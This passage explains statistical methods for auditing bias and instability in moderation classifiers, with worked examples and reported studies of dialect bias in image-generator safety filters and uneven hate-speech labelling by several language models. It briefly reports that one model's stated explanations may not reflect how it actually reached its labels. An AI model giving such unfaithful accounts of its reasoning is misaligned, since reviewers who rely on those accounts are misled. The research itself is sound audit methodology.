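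The auditor chooses a limit for the audit value and rejects the claim of fairness if the lower end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is above that limit. Suppose the limit is 1.25, and 400 inputs have an average ratio of 1.4 with a standard deviation of 2. The lower end is 1.4 − 1.645 × 2/√400 = 1.24, so the auditor can't reject the claim. With 900 inputs and the same average and standard deviation, the lower end is 1.29, so the auditor can reject it. In large samples, a classifier that meets the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of failing the test.

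Failing to reject the claim doesn't prove that the classifier is fair. In the first case, the estimate was already above the limit, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. To show that a classifier meets the limit, the auditor needs a confidence interval whose upper end is below it. Very confident predictions can also distort the average. If a harmless comment scores 0.001 and a similar one scores 0.01, the second has ten times the loss, although both scores are excellent.

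Resampling comments doesn't account for the way small shifts in the embeddings give comments different neighbours. Maity calls the expected effect on the score the audit volatility:

volatility = average of |score with the original embeddings − score with shifted embeddings|

If every comparison lies between 0 and 1, exchanging one of k neighbours changes the average comparison by at most 1/k. The volatility is therefore at most the expected number of exchanges per comment divided by k. Using more neighbours reduces the effect of each exchange but brings in less similar comments. A score that takes the largest gap among the neighbours is much less stable, since a single exchange can move it from 0 to 1.

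The random shifts that test a list of violations can also be used to estimate the volatility. A comparison of two filters should use the same shifted embeddings for both in each repetition. If filter A has a consistency of 0.92 and filter B has 0.90, and each figure varies by 0.03, the order may still be reliable, because the two scores could rise and fall together. The embeddings are probably not responsible for A's lead if A is ahead in 98 of 100 repetitions, but they may be if it is ahead in only 60.

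### What an audit report must state

Ding and colleagues recommend that a report state where the shared tolerance came from, how the auditor drew the pairs, and how accurate the same version of the model was. They would include the tolerances that the models set for themselves only as a diagnostic. A report on a text filter also needs to describe the distance and the uncertainty, and could be as short as this invented one:

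| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Version 3.1 of the filter, with its scores and its decisions at a cut-off of 0.5 |
| Distance | Straight-line distance between length-1 embeddings from a named model that is separate from the filter |
| Radius and tolerance | 0.15 and 0.10, which the auditor fixed beforehand using human judgments of 400 other pairs |
| Pairs | 2,000 identity swaps from 200 templates, with the texts and the random seed published |
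| Coverage | 1,940 of the 2,000 pairs lie within the radius |
| Unsuitable pairs | People said that 4% of a sample of these pairs deserve different outputs |
| Violation rate | 12% for scores, with a 95% interval of 9% to 15% from resampling templates; 7% for decisions |
| Mean excess | 0.03, with results for tolerances of 0.05 and 0.20 in an appendix |
| Accuracy | Share of abusive and of harmless comments that the same version classifies correctly |

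If the report uses neighbours, it should also state how many it used, the archive they came from and the volatility. Zhao and Ng point out that a person's residual can change when the reference population changes, even if the prediction stays the same.

A second evaluation method helps check the choice of formula. Berrayana and colleagues ranked five language models for nationality bias using multiple-choice questions, a language model as judge, and the sentiment of the models' responses. Llama 3.1 8B came last on the multiple-choice questions, second with the judge and third on sentiment, even though all three methods covered the same nationalities and used about the same number of prompts. The researchers suggest that the rankings differed partly because the multiple-choice questions penalised the model for cautiously declining to answer.

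The report should also include the violating pairs, with both texts, their distance and their scores. Readers can then judge whether the worst pairs deserved the same output. Ben-David and colleagues want measures of unfairness to keep this kind of evidence about individuals, so that someone harmed by a classifier can use it to seek redress.

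## Telling group bias from general instability

An audit may find that a filter changes its decision in 12 per cent of identity swaps, for example by keeping a comment about a Christian and removing the same comment about a Muslim. But if the filter also changes 12 per cent of its decisions when comments are reworded without changing the religion, the swaps are little evidence of how it treats religion. The filter is unstable, meaning that small changes of any kind can alter its output. People disagree about whether instability alone makes a filter biased.

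### Two views of when inconsistency is bias

On one view, any unequal treatment of similar cases wrongs the person who is treated worse. Ben-David and colleagues relate this to comparative justice, the philosophical idea that treatment can be unjust because it differs from how others are treated. If someone's harmless comment is removed while a near-copy stays up, they can cite the copy as evidence that they were wronged. They don't have to show that religion was the reason, or that the same thing has happened to anyone else.

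On the other view, bias requires a pattern that burdens a group, so a filter that makes random mistakes about everybody would be bad but not discriminatory. Discrimination law also compares individuals, but the comparison is with someone who differs in a protected attribute such as sex or religion.

*Measurement and Fairness* treats individual and group fairness as conflicting ideas and says the dispute is about how much value to place on the experiences of individual people. Binns thinks the same principle can support both. Luck egalitarians hold that nobody should be worse off because of circumstances outside their control. Belonging to a disfavoured group is one such circumstance, and so is posting a comment when numerical noise pushes its score over the cut-off.

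This is a good reason to take instability seriously, but group bias needs a different remedy. An operator can reduce random variation by averaging a filter's scores over several rewordings of a comment, but averaging would not remove a steady bias against one group. One well-matched pair of comments proves that the filter treated them unequally, but showing that it is biased against a group requires more evidence.

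### The direction of the gaps

One source of evidence is the signed gap, which is the score of one version minus the score of the other. If a filter is merely unstable, the Muslim version of a comment should score higher about as often as the Christian version does, and the gaps should average out near zero. However, an average of zero can also hide large gaps in opposite directions, as in this invented example with a cut-off of 0.5:

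| Harmless comment about | Christian version | Muslim version | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| Sport | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Immigration | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Schools | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

The average signed gap is 0, but the average size of the gaps is 0.35, and the filter makes opposite decisions about the two versions of every comment. The four rows aren't enough to tell whether this is noise or a bias that depends on the topic. The auditor could write ten more comments about food. If the direction were random, the Muslim version would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring higher in all ten. If it does score higher in all ten, the filter is probably biased against Muslims who write about food, however it scores comments about immigration.

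A non-zero average can also be due to chance. Suppose the signed gaps average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.30. With 100 independent templates, the margin of error is about 0.06, so the true average could be zero. With 400, the margin is about 0.03, so the average is unlikely to be due to chance.

The auditor should calculate the average separately for harmless and hateful comments, because the same change in score affects them differently. Scoring a harmless comment that mentions Muslims too high may silence its author, while scoring a hateful one too low leaves Muslims exposed to abuse. A filter that gives lower scores to every comment about Muslims would block fewer of the harmless comments but also miss more of the hateful ones.

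### Counting who is worse off

In a set of Christian–Muslim swaps, the two groups always have equal violation rates, because every violation contains one comment about each group. Comparing the rates therefore can't show whether the classifier is biased against one group. Ben-David and colleagues prove more generally that if a measure doesn't record which member of an unequal pair was mistreated, it can give two groups the same score even when all the harm falls on one of them.

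They propose giving each individual a harm score and comparing the averages across groups. In one version, the score is the probability that a randomly drawn comparator would prove that the individual was mistreated. Suppose ten harmless comments are all similar to one another, five about group A and five about group B. The filter removes one comment about A and three about B. It keeps the other six, so for each removed comment, a random draw from the ten has a 0.6 probability of picking a similar comment that was kept.

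| Group | Comments | Removed | Harm score of each removed comment | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

In this case, comparing the shares of comments removed would give the same threefold difference. The two measures give different results if one of the removed comments about B is actually a threat and so isn't similar to any other comment. Its harm score is then zero, and the average for comments about B falls to 0.24, although the filter still removes 60 per cent of them. Someone whose comment was removed can also cite the six that stayed up, which an equal-rates test doesn't identify.

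Noise can still produce a difference between the group averages. The auditor can check for this by shuffling the group labels at random and recalculating the difference. With only ten comments, shuffling produces a difference at least as large as the one in the table about half the time, so the table is no evidence of bias against B. The same proportions in a larger sample could be evidence of bias.

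### A control of equal size

Another way to separate bias from instability is to measure the effect of rewording each comment in a way that has nothing to do with the group, and subtract it from the effect of swapping the identity. If identity swaps reverse 12 per cent of decisions and neutral rewordings reverse 3 per cent, about 9 percentage points need another explanation. The rewording should be about as large a change as the swap, because bigger changes usually have bigger effects.

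Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, used this design on the safety filters of image generators, which check a user's written prompt before the generator draws a picture. They started with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English. The language model GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in five dialects: African American, Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and colloquial Singaporean English.

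The control was random typing errors. For each prompt, a program adjusted the number of errors until the misspelled version was as similar to the original as the dialect version was, as measured by CLIP embeddings. The researchers calculated how much the dialect and the typos each changed the share of prompts flagged, then subtracted the typos' effect from the dialect's. They call the difference the bias gap. The table gives some results in percentage points.

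| Filter and type of prompt | Dialect | Change with dialect | Change with typos | Bias gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmless | Chicano | +28.2 | −0.1 | +28.3 |
| NSFW-T, harmless | African American | +16.8 | 0.0 | +16.8 |
| NSFW-T, harmless | Indian | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| NSFW-T, harmless | Jamaican | −7.5 | −0.1 | −7.4 |
| LatentGuard, harmless | African American | +4.3 | +3.1 | +1.2 |
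| OpenAI, harmful | African American | −3.1 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| OpenAI, harmful | Jamaican | −4.6 | −2.8 | −1.8 |

NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier, flagged 15.6 per cent of the harmless prompts in standard English and 43.8 per cent of their Chicano versions. Typos that changed the prompts by the same amount had almost no effect, so general instability can't explain the increase. It does explain most of the increase for LatentGuard, which compares prompts with a list of harmful concepts. LatentGuard's flag rate rose by 4.3 points on harmless African American prompts and by 3.1 points on prompts with typos. General instability also explains more than half of the fall in OpenAI's detection of harmful Jamaican prompts.

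The filters erred in different directions. NSFW-T flagged harmless Jamaican prompts less often than standard ones, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint missed more harmful prompts in most of the dialects than in standard English. LatentGuard's detection rate for harmful prompts was 15 percentage points higher in African American English than in standard English. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, but the extra flags were correct, and the error was missing the same content in standard English. This is still unequal treatment, because the filter enforces its rules more strictly against people who write in the dialect.

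Typing errors are an imperfect control for harmful prompts because they can break the words that a filter detects. In one example, typos lowered the NSFW-T score of a gory prompt from 0.77 to 0.13, while the African American version raised it to 0.84. Subtracting the typos' negative effect makes the bias gap larger. A standard English rewording at the same distance from the original would be a fairer comparison. The problem is smaller for harmless prompts, where typos barely changed NSFW-T's decisions.

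Indian English is a second control. Its harmless prompts were about as similar to the originals (0.75) as the Singaporean ones (0.74), but NSFW-T's bias gap was zero for Indian English and 5.3 points for Singaporean English. The filter was therefore reacting to particular features of the wording as well as to the amount of change.

The dialect prompts are the weakest part of the design because no native speakers wrote or checked them. The harmless Chicano versions had an average similarity of only 0.61 to the originals, compared with 0.56 between different prompts of the same category. Kim and colleagues had a second language model translate every prompt back into standard English and found negligible changes in toxicity and content. That makes a change of meaning less likely, but the prompts may still exaggerate how speakers of the dialect write.

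To look for the cause, they also trained their own filters with the same architecture as NSFW-T. When all the training prompts were in standard English, the false-alarm rates for dialect and standard prompts differed by 11.5 points on average. When 1 per cent of the training prompts were in dialect, the difference fell below 0.2 points. With 0.5 per cent, it averaged 5.2 points but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.8 across ten training runs. Random variation in training can therefore become a steady bias in the one filter that an operator deploys.

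### Excess error within templates

When an audit covers several groups, each group can serve as a control for the others. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, did this with HateCheck, a published set of 3,728 short test statements labelled as hateful or not. They used 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 not, that HateCheck fills in identically for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. In September 2026, they gave the statements to four language models from Chinese companies and asked for a label and a brief reason.

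For each group, they calculated

excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six)

where an error counts as 1 and a correct label as 0. A template that a model gets wrong for all seven groups adds nothing, because it is equally hard whichever group it names. A template that a model gets wrong only for women adds 1 to the total for women and subtracts one-sixth from the total for each other group. Random mistakes would be spread over the seven groups, and the excess errors would stay close to zero.

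| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates whose label depended on the group | Excess misses for women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 |

All four models scored very well on balanced accuracy, which gives hateful and harmless statements equal weight. But Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful statements about women (about 10 per cent), compared with an average of about 1.5 per cent for the other groups. The 95 per cent interval for this excess error is 5.4 to 11.2 percentage points, and DeepSeek's is 2.3 to 6.6. Hy4's label changed with the group named in about 34 templates, and in 30 of those it missed the version about women. General instability would be very unlikely to concentrate the errors on one group like this.

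HateCheck also contains misspelled copies of some statements, which allow another test for noise. Suppose a model misses 10 of 100 originals and 10 of their 100 copies. If the misses were independent, it would miss both versions in about one pair. If it misses both in six pairs, the correlation between the errors is 0.56. Hy4 tended to miss a statement about women and its misspelled copy together, and the correlation on such pairs was 0.55.

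The models' explanations suggest what went wrong. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but described the version about women as personal dislike of an individual. In 22 of the 30 templates, its explanations used this kind of reason for the statement about women and cited protected-group status for at least one other group. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so these explanations are evidence about the model's stated standard rather than the computation behind its answers.

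Some of these swaps may not be perfectly symmetrical. English speakers often say "that woman" just to pick out a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. A threat to murder "that woman" could therefore be less clearly about sex than a threat to murder "that trans person" is about gender identity. But this can't explain all the misses, since Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening".

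Wang and Song tested whether the models lacked a clear rule by adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic but doesn't mention immigration status. Excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes were small enough to be chance. Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 statements that it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants weren't on the list.

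Comparing matched inputs can also show that an apparent group bias comes partly from differences in the test statements. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of the harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6 per cent for any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical templates, the excess fell to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms were on slurs that Black speakers use among themselves, and HateCheck includes such statements for only some groups. Flagging them still harms the speakers, but it isn't a case of treating the same sentence differently depending on the group.

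These results apply to short, artificial English sentences. Wang and Song note that classifiers from 2021 showed a similar gap for women, so the gap has persisted through a complete change in the technology, at least in some models.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Hy4 and MiniMax have almost the same balanced accuracy, but Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women and MiniMax missed only two. So they gave opposite labels to at least 30 of those statements. MiniMax made its mistakes elsewhere; for instance, it flagged 27 of 173 statements that quote hate speech to oppose it. Wang and Song cite a 2025 study by Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes, which found that moderation systems based on language models often label identical content differently, especially content about certain groups.

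If one forum removes a comment that another forum, using a different model, would have kept, the commenter has a weak complaint, since two decision-makers may have different rules. The complaint is stronger when one forum changes its model and calls the new one equally good. A forum that replaced MiniMax with Hy4 would see little change in accuracy on HateCheck but would leave up more abuse of women.

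Disagreement also gives an auditor an argument against an operator, who might say that an accurate filter has to treat groups unequally. MiniMax treated the groups almost equally at nearly the same accuracy, which makes that claim hard to believe for these statements. The operator could still object that MiniMax flags too much counter-speech, so the comparison should cover the kinds of comment that the forum receives.

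Agreement between models is limited evidence that they are right, because they can share the same errors. All four models made the same mistake on 26 statements, compared with about 2.7 expected if their errors were independent. Of these, 24 were general abuse such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck doesn't count as hate speech because it targets no protected group. The models appear to apply a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck does, so a majority vote among them would not correct the difference.

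### An audit that measured both problems separately

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) audited the fairness and robustness of four commercial moderation services: OpenAI's endpoint, Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation and Clarifai. The services have changed since the audit appeared in January 2025, but its design shows why an auditor has to combine the two measurements.

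To measure fairness, Achara and Chhabra compared the share of comments about each group that each service flagged, using comments from Jigsaw's toxicity data. OpenAI's gap was 13.2 percentage points between comments about heterosexual people and comments about other sexual orientations, 7.4 points for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. Each group's comments are different, so some of the gap may be justified if more of the comments about one group are abusive. They partly controlled for this by repeating the comparison on comments that a separate classifier had labelled as negative about the people they mention.

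Equal flagging rates are also weak evidence of quality. A random baseline that flagged every comment with probability one-half did well on fairness. Google's service came close to this baseline but flagged more comments than the others. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 narrowed Perspective's gaps and widened Google's, so the ranking of the services depends on the cut-off, which the operator controls.

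The researchers tested robustness by changing the comments in two ways. A program translated a sentence into German and back, or GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rewrote the whole comment. The table gives the resulting change in the share of comments flagged, in percentage points.

| Service | Translation, gender | Rewriting, gender | Translation, sexual orientation | Rewriting, sexual orientation |
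|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.9 | 20.1 | 5.7 | 31.8 |
| Perspective | 1.3 | 7.3 | 2.6 | 14.4 |
| Google | 3.9 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 14.6 |
| Clarifai | 1.7 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 8.9 |

The rewriting often softened the comments, so some of the change in the classifiers' outputs was justified. One rewrite turned "NASTY WOMAN" into "fierce woman". Achara and Chhabra checked 300 harmful comments by hand and found that rewriting had made 35 of them harmless.

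The robustness score is the difference between two averages, so opposite changes cancel out. If rewriting the comments causes a service to flag 20 it had kept and keep 20 it had flagged, the score is zero even though 40 decisions changed. The auditor should count the two kinds of change separately.

Rewriting comments changed all four services' decisions more for comments about sexual orientation than for comments about gender. This may mean that instability affects some people more than others, but the subsets differ in content, and a service that initially flags more comments has more flags that rewriting could remove. The robustness scores also combine all the groups within each subset. To learn whether instability affects gay people more than heterosexual people, an auditor would have to rewrite comments about each group and compare how many decisions change.

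### Nearness to the decision boundary

Instability can burden one group even when the noise is the same for everyone. Suppose a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 scores harmless comments about group A at 0.20 and harmless comments about group B at 0.40. It keeps all of them, so it makes no errors for either group. Now suppose each rewording moves the score up or down by 0.15, with equal probability. The filter still keeps every comment about A, but it removes the half of the comments about B whose scores rise to 0.55.

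Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this robustness bias. It occurs when one group's inputs lie significantly closer to the decision boundary, the line where a classifier switches from one decision to the other, than other inputs do. With d(x) for an input's distance from the boundary, they measure it as

RB = |P(d(x) > τ | in the group) − P(d(x) > τ | not in the group)|

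counting only inputs that the classifier gets right. Here τ is the size of change that the auditor is worried about. In their illustration, a classifier is 100 per cent accurate, but 70 per cent of one group lies within τ of the boundary and only 30 per cent of another does. A different boundary, also with 100 per cent accuracy, puts 30 per cent of each group at risk. The first classifier has a robustness bias of 0.4 and the second has none, though a test of accuracy can't tell them apart.

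Auditors can rarely calculate the exact distance from an input to a large neural network's decision boundary. An attack gives an upper limit by finding a changed input that receives a different decision. Certification methods give a lower limit by proving that no change smaller than that limit can alter the decision. Nanda and colleagues tested image classifiers and in almost every case found subgroups that were less robust than others, sometimes divided by race or gender. For a text filter, an auditor can get a rough estimate by rewording each comment 20 times and comparing how often the decision changes for each group.

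An auditor who measures only how far the scores move on average would miss the problem, because that average is 0.15 for both groups in the example. The problem is visible in the scores before any rewording, which have a signed gap of 0.20. This is a reason to examine scores even when all the decisions are correct.

### Variation within groups and distance between them

People from different groups may also phrase the same request differently. Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, propose measuring how much a language model's answers vary within a group's phrasings separately from how far they differ between groups. Applied to a filter, the first can be the entropy of its decisions, which is 0 when they are all the same and 1 when they split evenly. The second can be the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no decision is the difference between the shares removed. With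 ten wordings from each group, three filters might give these results:

| Removed, A's wordings | Removed, B's wordings | Variation within A | Variation within B | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.4 |

The first filter is unstable without favouring either group. The second is completely stable within each group but treats the groups in opposite ways. The third has both problems, and its instability mostly affects group A.

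Zhong and colleagues define variation within a group slightly differently, as the uncertainty that remains when the exact wording is fixed. If a filter always gives the same text the same decision, this uncertainty is zero, however much the wording affects the decision. An auditor of such a filter should therefore calculate the entropy across all the wordings, as in the table.

In one experiment, language models produced five rewordings of each prompt in styles meant to represent Black and white women and men. The distances between responses to different groups' prompts were mostly between 0.14 and 0.22, with a maximum of 0.28. Removing signs of the writer's group from the prompts and generating several versions reduced the maximum to 0.22. Chance produces some distance in any finite sample, so an auditor should compare these distances with the distance between responses to two random halves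 of a single group's prompts.

### Bias inside a neighbourhood

A filter may treat two groups equally overall and still disadvantage one of them in comments on a particular subject. Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection*, look for this by comparing groups among the neighbours of a single input. The local bias against a group is

share of other neighbours with the good outcome − share of the group's neighbours with the good outcome

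Suppose 20 similar comments about food include ten by Muslims and ten by other people. If the filter keeps five of the Muslims' comments and nine of the others, the local bias is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The local bias among comments about immigration might be −0.4, and the two would cancel in a forum-wide average.

An auditor who can choose the neighbourhood freely can find almost any result, so Ayoobi and colleagues set three conditions. The neighbourhood should be large enough that a few exceptional cases don't determine the result. It should include every sampled input that lies between two of its members, so that the auditor can't leave out inconvenient ones. Taking every sampled input within a fixed radius satisfies this condition for common distances such as straight-line distance. The neighbourhood should also contain a reasonable mix of groups, which they measure by entropy. A split of ten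 and ten has an entropy of 1, while a split of one and 19 has an entropy of 0.29, and the single member of the smaller group may be atypical.

Even the ten–ten example is weak evidence on its own. If group made no difference, a gap of at least 0.4 in either direction would occur by chance about 14 per cent of the time. Ayoobi and colleagues therefore combine evidence from several neighbourhoods, such as the nearest 10 and the nearest 100 inputs, and give a neighbourhood's result less weight when the neighbourhood's quality is in doubt. Their method detected bias better than an earlier one based on the same kind of structured argument. The neighbourhoods can overlap, though, so an auditor shouldn't treat them as independent evidence.

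### Consistent mistakes

All these comparisons can show no difference between groups when a filter is wrong about every group. For example, a filter might give a score of 0.90 to any comment that mentions a religion. Swapping "Christian" for "Muslim" never changes its output, so every signed gap is zero, and no religion has any excess error. But the filter removes every harmless comment about a mosque, a church or a temple. An auditor would discover this by comparing the comments with versions that mention no religion, or by checking the decisions against correct labels.

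Wang and Song found that MiniMax's errors on quoted hate speech were spread evenly across the seven groups, so identity swaps would not expose them. The errors would still burden people who quote abuse to report it or argue against it, and members of a group that receives more abuse probably have more reason to do both.

Pursuing consistency for its own sake can make matters worse. Ben-David and colleagues describe a group of similar people of whom only one gets the good outcome. If a filter keeps one of 100 similar harmless comments and removes the rest, 99 commenters can complain of unequal treatment. The operator can make the filter consistent by removing the last comment too. That ends every complaint based on comparison, but it helps none of the 99 and harms the one commenter whom the filter had treated correctly.
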